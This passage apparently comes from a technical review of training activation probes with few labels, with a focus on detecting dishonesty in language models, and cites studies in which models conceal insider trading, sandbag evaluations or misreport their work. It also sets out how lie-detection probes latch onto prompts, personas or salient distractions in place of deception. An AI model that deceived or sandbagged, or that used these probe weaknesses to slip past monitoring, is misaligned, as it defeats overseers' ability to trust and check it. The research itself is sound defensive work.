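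The method uses only labelled examples, 1,500 in total, each labelled for every concept. Labelling examples for hair colour is easy because a person can write the colour into the prompt. Telling a model to lie is just as easy, but the block may then reflect the instruction rather than lying itself, as with the coin toss described earlier.

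## Estimating a probe from a handful of positive examples

Without a list of candidate features, a researcher has to estimate the direction from the activations. Many directions fit ten labels, so the result depends heavily on the estimator, the rule for choosing among them. Simple estimators suit this case because they need only a few quantities, some of which the researcher can compute from the unlabelled pool.

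### Four estimators

Let $\bar{x}^+$ and $\bar{x}^-$ be the average positive and the average negative activation.

| Estimator | Score of an activation $x$ | What the pool can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | $(\bar{x}^+-\bar{x}^-)\cdot x$ | A stand-in for $\bar{x}^-$ |
| Linear discriminant analysis | $\big(\Sigma^{-1}(\bar{x}^+-\bar{x}^-)\big)\cdot x$ | A stand-in for $\bar{x}^-$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ |
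| Cosine | $\cos(x,\bar{x}^+)-\cos(x,\bar{x}^-)$ | A stand-in for $\bar{x}^-$ |
| Regularised logistic regression | $w\cdot x+b$ | Nothing directly |

The pool's average stands in for the negative mean. If a share $p$ of the pool is positive, this average lies a fraction $p$ of the way from the negative mean to the positive mean. Subtracting it from the positive mean therefore gives $1-p$ times the true difference between the two means. The result has the right direction for any $p < 1$, and nearly the full length when the concept is rare.

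Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects the difference of means for noise by multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much activations of the same class vary along each direction. This reduces the weight of the noisier directions. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, and the researcher knows the means and $\Sigma$ exactly, no probe ranks activations better. In 4,096 dimensions $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, so estimating it takes a large pool of activations rather than ten labeled examples.

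The cosine score depends only on the angle between activations, so an activation can't get an extreme score just because it is unusually long.

Logistic regression minimises

$$\sum_i c_i\log\!\big(1+e^{-t_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\big)+\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2C},$$

where $t_i$ is $+1$ for a positive and $-1$ for a negative, and the weights $c_i$ can make both classes count equally. Without the last term the weights would grow forever, because some boundary always separates ten labels. When $C$ is small and the classes count equally, the direction approaches the difference of means. When $C$ is large, it approaches the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. The pool can affect the result only through an earlier step, such as rescaling the activations.

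A theoretical result shows a similar split between the roles of the labels and the pool. *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* (2025) studies simplified attention networks whose prompts contain labelled and unlabelled points from two Gaussian groups. A network with one layer learns the best estimator that uses only the labelled points. Deeper networks can also use the matrix $X^{T}X$, which for centred data is the covariance matrix up to scale.

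### Ten positives in 4,096 dimensions

The Gaussian model used earlier for PCA, with a shift of $D$ and noise of $s$ in each of $d$ directions, also shows how far a few positives go. With $n$ labelled positives, and so many negatives that their mean is practically exact, the difference of means has an AUROC of about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D^2}{s\sqrt{2\,(D^2+d\,s^2/n)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below the given value. If there are only $n$ negatives too, the noise term doubles to $2ds^2/n$. The table takes $d=4{,}096$ and $D=4s$.

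| Labelled positives | AUROC, many negatives | AUROC, equal number of negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.989 |

The ceiling is 0.998. A probe estimated from ten positive examples falls far short of it because the average of those examples still contains noise of $s/\sqrt{10}$ in every direction. Over 4,096 directions, this noise adds up to a vector about $20s$ long, five times as long as the shift the researcher is looking for.

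Real activations are correlated, so most of their noise lies in fewer directions. This can help the probe a great deal, but it can also hurt it. The next table compares three noise patterns, each with ten positives, many negatives and noise of $s$ along the concept's direction. "Partial correction" replaces $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma+s^2I$, which limits how much weight low-noise directions can gain.

| Noise | Difference of means | LDA | Partial correction |
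|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ in all 4,096 directions | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| $s$ in 100 directions, $0.1s$ in the rest | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| $4s$ in 50 directions, $s$ in 50, $0.1s$ in the rest | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

In the second row, the difference of means has to average away noise in only about 100 directions, so ten positives are nearly enough. LDA loses this advantage because it scales up the 3,996 low-noise directions until they are as noisy as the others. In the last row, 50 strong nuisances overwhelm the difference of means. Partial correction does well in both cases, but it requires choosing how much correction to apply.

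These figures assume the researcher knows $\Sigma$ exactly. If $\Sigma$ were estimated from 8,192 activations, LDA's 0.71 would drop to about 0.65. With fewer than 4,096 activations, the estimated matrix has no inverse.

A subtler problem is that the pool's covariance includes the variation that the concept itself causes. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ in every direction and half the pool is positive, the variance is $5s^2$ along the concept's direction and $s^2$ elsewhere. LDA then divides the concept's weight by five, as it would for a nuisance, which lowers the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.54. If only 1% of the pool is positive, the AUROC falls only to 0.68. Multiplying by the half-positive pool's covariance would raise the AUROC to 0.98, but it would also amplify any strong nuisance. The researcher can't tell from the covariance alone whether to divide or multiply. Estimating the covariance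 from known negatives avoids the problem for LDA.

The model also assumes that every positive shifts by the same amount. But in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found that most individual image and text tokens belonging to a concept scored in the same range as tokens that didn't, while a few scored extremely high. Relying on those few improved detection by up to 14 points on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Averaging over a long text can therefore dilute the concept before any estimator is applied.

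### Few positives and many negatives

According to the formula, extra negatives raise the AUROC at ten positives by about 0.06. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) measured the gain on real activations in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a 2025 workshop paper. Earlier tests, including those of Kantamneni and colleagues, had reduced both classes together or made positives only moderately rare.

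They first trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B to recognise spam emails, then tested those probes on text messages without retraining. The second task was to recognise dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, the honesty benchmark. They tried 13 probes, including linear, cosine and sparse-autoencoder probes, and trained each with ten random seeds. They compared training on all available negatives with training on only as many negatives as positives. The table gives the gain from the extra negatives, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC at 1 to 10 positives.

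| Test | Positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails (1,750 negatives) | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Emails (1,750 negatives) | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK (340 negatives) | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK (340 negatives) | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text messages, probes trained on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text messages, probes trained on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

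With 4,096 directions of equal noise, the formula also predicts a gain of about 0.06 at 100 positives, but no such gain appeared. With 200 directions, it predicts gains of 0.035 at 10 positives and 0.002 at 100, much closer to the observed results. The comparison is rough because the best probes weren't all differences of means, but it suggests that a few hundred directions contain most of the noise that matters.

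The gains on emails and MASK are real but modest, and they mostly disappeared on unfamiliar text, where a monitor for dishonesty would have to work. The tests were also easier than the intended use. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that Gemma classified correctly when asked, so asking Gemma would have given a perfect score. They also picked the five best probes using test results, which somebody with only ten positives couldn't do. Finally, their negatives were labelled, which makes the problem different from that of a company with thousands of ordinary transcripts that are unlabelled and probably negative.

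On the spam task, larger Qwen3 models often needed fewer positive examples to reach the same performance, but not with every increase in size. On text messages, the model with 1.7 billion parameters sometimes beat the one with 4 billion.

Synthetic positives gave a similar gain. GPT-4o-mini generated new spam emails from the 1 to 10 real ones, in batches of up to five, and a script removed exact duplicates. Doubling the number of positives this way worked best for the top five probes, raising AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, roughly as much as doubling the real emails would have. Tripling worked best on average across all 13 probes. Performance got worse at ten or twenty times the original number, and Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails.

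That would fit how averages work. If all the synthetic emails share a style that shifts activations, the average positive contains half of that shift when adding them doubles the number of positives, and 95% of it when there are twenty times as many positives. Cosine probes, which use the average directly, got much worse, while sparse-autoencoder probes kept improving. A language model can imitate spam because spam is familiar, but for a form of dishonesty that nobody has described before, it may only write variations on the few examples it is given.

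### Self-training

Self-training lets the probe label the pool:

1. Fit a probe to the labelled examples.
2. Score every activation in the pool.
3. Treat the most confident predictions as labels.
4. Refit the probe on the real and the predicted labels, and repeat.

It relies on the confident predictions being mostly right, or on their errors averaging out. In the worked example, the probe estimated from ten positives and a pool of 10,000 activations, half of them positive, has an AUROC of 0.71. Labeling the top half of its scores positive and the bottom half negative gives labels that are only 65% correct. Yet a difference of means fitted to these labels has an AUROC of about 0.96, because the errors mostly cancel over thousands of activations.

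If 1% of the pool is positive and the probe labels the 100 highest-scoring examples as positive, only about six of those labels are correct. Refitting the probe to these 100 examples and the original ten lowers the AUROC to about 0.65. Self-labeling can also fail when a nuisance such as layout splits the pool more sharply than the concept does. Each round can then move the probe closer to detecting layout, while its predictions become more confident.

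*Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of self-training on activations to detect hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false. The method used 32 labelled answers to learn a vector. Adding this vector to the activations at a middle layer moves the last-layer activations of true and false answers further apart. The method then labelled other answers, requiring the share of false ones to match the share among the 32, kept only the most confident labels, and trained again. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it reached an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.855 for full supervision.

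This is the best result for self-training here, but the added vector may account for some of it. The constraint also requires the labelled answers to be a random sample. Even then, an estimate of the share of false answers from 32 labels can easily be off by nine percentage points, and an estimate from hand-picked positives would be meaningless.

*HaloScope* (2024) starts with unlabelled answers, uses a score to split them into two noisy groups, and trains a classifier to tell the groups apart. The method therefore depends on how well the score reflects whether an answer is true.

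In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) tested the labelling step at scale. They took pairs of chatbot replies from three datasets that record which reply is better, trained a probe on up to 500 pairs, and used it to label up to 50,000 more. With Qwen 3 0.6B, the labels were right 57.7%, 62.1% or 75.3% of the time, depending on the dataset. When asked directly which reply was better, the same model did no better than chance, though a 14-billion-parameter model reached 89.9% on the easiest dataset. The labels were used to train a language model, not a better probe, so this experiment doesn't show whether the loop improves a probe.

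*Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar method to images. A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predicts the species from those concepts. Hu, Huang and colleagues gave each unlabelled image the weighted average of its nearest labelled neighbours' concept labels. They made a second set of labels by checking how well each concept matched the parts of the image, and trained the model to make the two sets agree. With concept labels for 10% of the bird images, the model predicted concepts with 90.9% accuracy, compared with 96.4% for the best model trained on all labels.

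The neighbours' contribution is less clear. Removing their labels slightly raised accuracy on the birds, to 91.0%, but lowered it on images of skin lesions from 73.7% to 70.1%. The "unlabelled" images also kept their species labels, which reveal a lot about wing colour, and no equivalent labels are available for dishonesty.

### Learning from positives and a pool

If a researcher has ten confirmed cases of dishonesty and a pool of 10,000 unchecked transcripts, there are no labelled negatives. Positive-unlabelled learning covers this case. Its simplest method treats the whole pool as negative. If one transcript in fifty is dishonest, 200 of those labels are wrong, twenty times the number of confirmed positives, but the difference of means shrinks by only 2%.

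It is also possible to correct the loss. Let $L_+(x)$ be the penalty if $x$ counts as positive and $L_-(x)$ the penalty if it counts as negative. The average penalty over the pool, with every member counted as negative, is

$$E_{\text{pool}}[L_-]=p\,E_{+}[L_-]+(1-p)\,E_{-}[L_-].$$

The last term is the one that normally requires labelled negatives. Solving for it gives the ordinary loss without any:

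$$p\,E_+[L_+]+(1-p)\,E_-[L_-]=p\,E_+[L_+]+E_{\text{pool}}[L_-]-p\,E_+[L_-].$$

The researcher has to know or guess $p$, the fraction of the pool that is positive, unless they only need to rank activations. The density of positives at $x$ divided by the density of the pool equals $P(y=1\mid x)/p$, so a perfect classifier of labelled positives versus the pool ranks activations in the same order as a perfect classifier of the concept.

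Both results assume that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, which is rarely true of dishonesty. People notice the reports that flatly contradict the log, so a probe trained on those reports learns to detect flat contradiction and classifies every subtle omission in the pool as honest. If the positives come from a deliberate attempt to provoke lies and the pool comes from ordinary use, the probe may learn to detect the provocation instead of dishonesty.

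Positive-unlabeled learning now has enough methods that papers such as *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) study how to compare them fairly. Tests of these methods on a language model's activations are hard to find and may not exist. One could run such a test on Tyagi and Heimersheim's data by hiding a known number of positives among the negatives and measuring how much performance falls.

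### Choosing which examples to label

Active selection uses the current probe to choose which activation a person should label next. The usual rule is to pick the activation whose score is closest to the threshold, on the assumption that a label is most informative where the probe's prediction is least certain.

In one dimension, choosing which examples to label greatly reduces the number needed. Earlier, finding a threshold with an error below 5% took 60 random labels, or 37 if the pool's distribution was known. Always labeling the midpoint of the remaining range takes only five, because each label halves the range. Similarly, with a list of 16,384 candidates, 14 labels are enough to leave one if each chosen example rules out half the remaining candidates, compared with 19 random labels for a 5% risk of error.

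Both cases require labels without errors, because one wrong label early on can eliminate the right answer. In 4,096 dimensions, the direction of a probe fitted to ten labels is also mostly noise, so its uncertainty about borderline cases mostly reflects that noise.

Labelling the highest-scoring activations makes more sense for a rare concept. In the worked example with 1% positives, checking the top 100 by hand would find about six new positives, compared with one in a random 100. Adding these labels raises the AUROC from 0.71 to about 0.75, while self-training on the same 100 activations lowered it to 0.65. However, the positives found this way resemble the first ten, so a kind of dishonesty that the first probe misses may never be labelled. These examples are also unsuitable for measuring performance, which needs a separate random sample.

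McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a similar rule for a different purpose in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probe on Llama-3.3-70B flags conversations that could lead to serious harm, and it passes the cases closest to its median score to a classifier that uses more compute. The combination did better than either the probe or the classifier alone. This suggests that a probe's uncertainty is somewhat informative, though they did not label the uncertain cases and retrain the probe on them.

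### Measured label-efficiency curves

The most direct evidence on how many labels a probe needs comes from training the same probe with increasing numbers of them. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) did this with sentences from company reports and news articles. Experts had marked whether each sentence concerned the environment, social matters or governance. The table shows the probe's accuracy on 500 test sentences, averaged over four open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters.

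| Concept | 100 labels | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 91.1% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 94.4% |
| Social matters | 86.5% | 88.4% | 89.2% | 90.2% |
| Governance | 81.3% | 84.0% | 85.3% | 86.8% |

Ten times as many labels add only three to six points. The result from the first hundred labels looks less impressive for governance, the rarest of the three concepts. In a separate test, a word list that found only 7% of the governance sentences still scored 74.1%, because most sentences are negative examples.

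A probe also has to beat asking the model, which needs no labels. With 100 labels, the probe was at least as accurate as the model's own answer in eight of twelve combinations of model and concept, and with 250 labels, in eleven. The comparison is less useful for dishonesty, since a model may keep lying when asked.

More elaborate methods don't necessarily need fewer labels. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) combines non-linear predictors from every layer and reports using as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. But Hazenoot and colleagues compared linear probes with concept vectors from the same family of predictors, and in seven of twelve combinations a linear probe with 100 labels matched the main concept vector with 1,000. With larger training sets, *Inside-Out* (2025) trained probes to recognise correct answers to factual questions and found almost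 no difference between using 1,000 and 2,000 training questions.

McKenzie and colleagues found that averaging across tokens worked best on small training sets, and that probes that learn which tokens to emphasise did better only with more data. Averaging adds no parameters to learn, and this advantage may outweigh the dilution that Goldberg and colleagues describe.

In the same study, adding 32 examples from the deployment setting, half high-stakes and half not, was enough to improve the AUROC of a probe trained on synthetic conversations. Even with 256 such examples, a probe also trained on the synthetic data did better than one trained on the 256 alone.

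## Weak labels combined with unlabelled data

Labels of the wrong kind, such as those on McKenzie and colleagues' synthetic conversations, can be useful if they are easy to collect. To detect dishonesty, a researcher can tell a model to be dishonest and use the instruction as the label. A researcher can also use correct labels for an easier task, such as judging simple facts, or labels for the real task from someone who often gets them wrong. Each kind of weak label leads to the intended concept only if a certain assumption holds.

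### Instructions as labels

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a probe on instructed dishonesty, and several later studies reused their method. One of these, *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), describes the training data as 306 contrast pairs, each built around a true statement such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris, France." The statement follows an instruction to pretend to be an honest person in one member of the pair and a dishonest person in the other. The probe is a logistic regression trained to predict from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. A new reply's score is the average of the probe's scores over its tokens.

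The researcher inserts the statement as the model's reply instead of having the model write it, and leaves out the last five tokens (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, 2026). The remaining words are the same after both instructions and usually stop before the fact is complete, so the probe can't rely on whether the statement is true. None of the 306 pairs contains a lie. The probe will detect deception only if an instruction to be dishonest changes activations in the same way as deceiving for some other reason.

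The first tests supported this assumption. They included scenarios in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation, and the probe's AUROC was above 0.96. But the probe sometimes gave high scores to completely honest replies, and follow-up work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. An AUROC measured within one scenario doesn't reflect false alarms on other kinds of text.

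Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma-2-9B and tested the resulting probe on ten deception datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.689. It reached 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance. On MASK questions whose answers the model knew, its AUROC was 0.374, so it tended to score honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Probes trained on each dataset's own labels reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Deception, or something that accompanies it in those datasets, was therefore decodable in almost all of them, but training on the instruction labels produced the wrong direction.

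Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the wording of the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer for 2.7% and the facts for 2.5%. They then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. Using the best of these for each dataset gave an average AUROC of 0.797, and a pair of instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC on MASK to 0.697.

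That average is an upper bound, because choosing the best instructions for each dataset required its test labels. A single pair chosen with 150 labelled examples from three of the datasets reached only 0.721. Ten labels would hardly help with this choice, because with five positives and five negatives, the measured AUROC of a probe that performs at chance has a standard error of about 0.19, larger than most of the differences between the candidates.

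More access to the model may not solve the problem either. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie detectors for four language models, varying how many hidden layers the detectors could access. More access did not always improve detection of kinds of lie that were absent from the training data.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used yes-no questions to investigate what instructed pairs teach a probe, if not deception. Llama-3.3-70B answered each question once as an ordinary assistant and once as a persona with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist who thinks the Moon landing was staged. In the first test, each answer came after the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could do well by detecting the persona prompt alone. In the second test, both answers came after the persona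 prompt. The third test used sums for which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one obeyed it. For example, if the prompt asked for square brackets, the correct answer was "(13)" and the wrong one was "[11]". The table shows the AUROC of four probes for ranking correct answers above false ones.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
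|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed honesty and dishonesty | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements about cities and translations | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Similar statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on instructed pairs fell below chance once both answers had the same prompt, so it seems to have relied largely on the prompt. How serious this is depends on the definition of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even if the model does not intend to deceive.

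The last row is the paper's own probe. Its training data were designed to separate truth from obedience by including orders to answer wrongly, which make the false answer the obedient one. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore expected. The second column is better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe from earlier work scored almost perfectly on this obedience test and two others, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

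### Correct labels on an easier task

The statements about cities and translations are an example of the second kind of weak label, where the labels are correct but for a task that people can easily check. A probe trained on them works on harder questions if the same direction separates true from false on both the easy and the hard task. The table shows one way this can fail. On easy statements, a true answer is usually also what a well-behaved assistant would say. In the last column, where the two differ, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.105.

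Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the classic test of this approach in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight open models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition questions, for example, the mistake was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

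They trained probes on Alice's easiest quarter of the questions and tested them on Bob's hardest quarter. The training labels fit two concepts, the truth and the model's output, because the model gives the correct answer on Alice's questions. On Bob's questions, a probe would do well if it had learned the truth but badly if it had learned the model's output.

A probe trained on Bob's answers ranked correct answers with an average AUROC of 0.53, and one trained on correct labels for Alice's questions reached 0.87. The table gives the share of this gap that each method recovered on Bob's hard questions.

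| Method | Training data | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 75% |
| Difference of means | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 69% |
| Logistic regression | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 68% |
| Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA on pair differences | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
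| CCS | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 15% |
| PCA on pair differences | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 36% |

The best method had an AUROC of 0.79, so training on easy labels can work fairly well. The last two rows are the most relevant to combining labels with a pool. CCS and PCA needed labels only to choose the sign, so they could also train on the hard questions and Bob's prompts, but this made them much worse. Mixing Alice's prompts with Bob's may have had the same effect as adding "Banana" to some prompts and "Shed" to others. Even a pool from the target task can therefore lead a search away from the concept.

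The choice of layer also mattered, because probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe achieved 95% of its best improvement over chance on the kind of easy questions it was trained on. This rule needs no labels from the target task. But for probes trained on labels, performance on easy questions poorly predicted performance on Bob's hard ones.

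They also tried to detect Bob's prompts as anomalies. They fitted a Gaussian to the probes' scores at all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new example lay from it. With supervised probes, this distance distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94. The method did less well on datasets where Bob's and Alice's answers differed little, so it was not just detecting the name. A researcher could use such a detector to choose which replies to check, but an unusual reply may still be honest.

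These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the models were small and a keyword triggered their errors. A model that misreports its own work does so without such a keyword, and it may represent the truth differently when it does.

### Noisy labels on the task itself

Labels for the right task can also be wrong. If the errors are random, the difference between the class means gets shorter but keeps its direction. With two classes of equal size and 20% of the labels wrong, it shrinks to 60% of its original length, and making up for this takes about 2.8 times as many labels. Noisy labels therefore work if the errors are unrelated to anything else in the activations.

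Suppose a labeller reads 100 reports without access to the logs. Forty are dishonest reports of failed tasks, twenty are honest reports of failed tasks, and forty are honest reports of successful tasks. The labeller marks every report of a failed task as dishonest, so 20% of the labels are wrong. Suppose dishonesty and failure shift activations by equal distances in perpendicular directions. The table shows the weight that the difference of means gives to each, relative to the weight it gives dishonesty when the labels are correct.

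| Labels | Weight on dishonesty | Weight on failure |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 20% wrong at random | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| 20% wrong, all of them honest reports of failure | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Random labelling errors reduce the probe's weights on dishonesty and failure by the same factor. The labeller's systematic errors make the probe mostly detect failure instead of dishonesty, and adding a million more labels of the same kind would not change that.

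Bob's answers are an extreme case of this. The probe trained on them averaged an AUROC of 0.53. On one arithmetic dataset it scored 0.26, which means it usually ranked wrong answers above right ones. These results may overstate the danger from human labellers, because the models had been fine-tuned to produce Bob's errors, which probably made those errors easy to decode. A human error that the model doesn't represent would be closer to random noise.

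### Combining easy labels with a pool

An unlabelled pool comes from the right task but doesn't indicate which concept is wanted. Easy labels do indicate this, but for the wrong task. The simplest way to combine them is to add two losses:

$$L(w)=L_{\text{CCS}}(w;\ \text{hard questions without labels})+\lambda\,L_{\text{sup}}(w;\ \text{easy questions with labels}).$$

The first term is the CCS loss, which many features can minimise. The second is the ordinary loss of a supervised probe, which penalises features that do badly on the easy task and determines which side of the probe means "true". The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

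The easy labels in the second term exclude a distraction only if it also varies in the easy data, independently of the truth. Suppose $w$ classifies the easy questions correctly, and let $u$ be the direction for agreement with a professor mentioned only in the hard questions. The easy activations don't vary along $u$, so $w+cu$ separates them exactly as well as $w$ for any number $c$. On the hard questions, a large $c$ makes the probe classify answers by whether the professor agrees with them. This can also give a very low CCS loss, because the professor agrees with exactly one answer in each pair.

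The researcher can also use an ensemble of, say, 256 candidate directions, such as the first principal components of the pair differences in the pool. After measuring each candidate's AUROC $a_i$ on the easy questions, they compute the final score as a weighted sum of the candidates' scores, with weights proportional to $e^{a_i/0.1}$. A candidate with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance. But if the other 255 are all at chance, the good candidate has only 18% of the total weight, so the ensemble depends on the errors of the others cancelling out.

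### How the combinations performed

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested both combinations. It also tested other methods, including CCS and PCA probes, a probe trained only on easy labels, and "bootstrapped" prompting, in which a model repeatedly labels examples using its own earlier labels. The models were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters that had not been trained as assistants. The easy task was judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. Adding other easy datasets made little difference in a preliminary test.

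Earlier evaluations mostly used convenient pools, in which nothing was more salient than truth, about half the examples were positive, and every question had an answer. Canavan and colleagues built pools that lacked each of these properties.

**Salient distractions.** The 8-billion-parameter model compared two solutions to a school maths problem, one right and one wrong. In one version, the prompt included a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra exclamation marks and question marks in one solution changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Cluster normalisation, which had helped with random words and Alice's opinion, did not noticeably help with the professor's answer.

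A second dataset contained political statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. With a prompt about political leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than correctness. With a prompt about factual correctness, the answers of every method except the PCA ensembles still matched leaning better. A researcher without labels would have mistaken these probes for falsehood detectors. With a prompt about whether online comments were sexually explicit, the answers of every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity labels about as well as explicitness labels, or better.

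Canavan and colleagues attribute these results to salience, but they didn't measure it separately. They took the methods' finding political leaning as evidence that it is more salient than correctness. That is reasonable, but it can't be used to predict which distraction the methods will find on a new dataset.

**Imbalanced pools.** Normalisation should work poorly when nearly all the claims in a pool are true or nearly all are false. If every claim is false, "True" is always the wrong answer and "False" always the right one, so subtracting the average activation for each answer should remove all the variance due to truth. If 1% of the claims are true, that variance should be only about 4% of its value in a balanced pool. As expected, CCS and PCA did worse on maths problems when every solution in the pool was correct. But when every solution was wrong, they did as well as with a balanced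 pool or better, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising.

Their other test is closer to the search for a rare kind of misbehaviour. Each example was a sequence of ten computer commands, either safe or part of an attempt to download and run malware. When 99% or 100% of the pool was safe, only the probe trained solely on easy labels had an AUROC above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. This probe doesn't use the pool, so an unbalanced pool can't harm it. With the smaller model, the probe scored only 0.67, whereas CCS reached 0.75 on a balanced pool.

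A probe could also do well on the command data through a shortcut, by detecting which model wrote the commands. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

**Questions without an answer.** The last pool mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions, which are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and intermediate scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues calculated the share of the variance in scores that came from variation among the maths solutions. This share would be 50% if both kinds of text had the same distribution of scores. It was below 60% for every method that didn't use labels from the target task, even though some of these methods ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. Their scores were therefore about as confident for opinions as for maths.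 CCS mostly learned to separate the two kinds of text.

The combined methods helped only on some tests. The PCA ensembles, for example, were robust to political leaning, but no method did well on every test. For rare malicious commands, using easy labels alone, without the unlabelled pool, gave the best result.

Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test fine-tuning or methods in which a strong model learns from a weak one's labels, and that some of the datasets are artificial, especially the mixture of maths and politics. They also acknowledge that they did not consider a model that deliberately interferes with the search. They point out that their combination resembles semi-supervised learning, except that their labelled and unlabelled sets differ mainly in difficulty rather than size. Results such as Castelli and Cover's assume that both sets come from the same distribution,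 so they don't establish how many easy labels would be enough.

### Classifiers that disagree

None of these methods could use labels from the hard task, except to choose the sign of some probes. With even ten such labels, a researcher could choose between a probe for political leaning and one for factual correctness, if both were available. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method for producing such alternatives.

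Their example is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can fit the labels by recognising either the animal or the background. The unlabelled pool also contains cows on sand. Lee and colleagues train several classifiers, $f_1, f_2, \dots$, that share most of a network, and minimise

$$\sum_i L_{\text{sup}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j}I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

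The first term makes every classifier fit the labels. In the second, $I$ is the mutual information between two classifiers' predictions on the pool. It measures how much knowing one prediction reduces uncertainty about the other, and is zero if the predictions are independent. Disagreement alone would not show that two classifiers use different features, because a classifier and its exact opposite always disagree but use the same feature. The last term keeps each classifier's share of positive predictions close to an assumed value, so that no classifier gives every example in the pool the same label.

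The researcher then labels the pool examples on which the classifiers disagree most and keeps the classifier that gets the most right. For example, a single photograph of a cow on sand could distinguish a classifier that relies on the animal from one that relies on the background.

Lee and colleagues tested this on images of waterbirds and landbirds, after removing every training image in which the bird didn't match its background. They measured accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. With four labels from the pool, their method did better than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. Its accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 36.0% when they chose in the same way between two classifiers trained without the disagreement term. The labels therefore helped only when training on the pool had produced classifiers that really differed.

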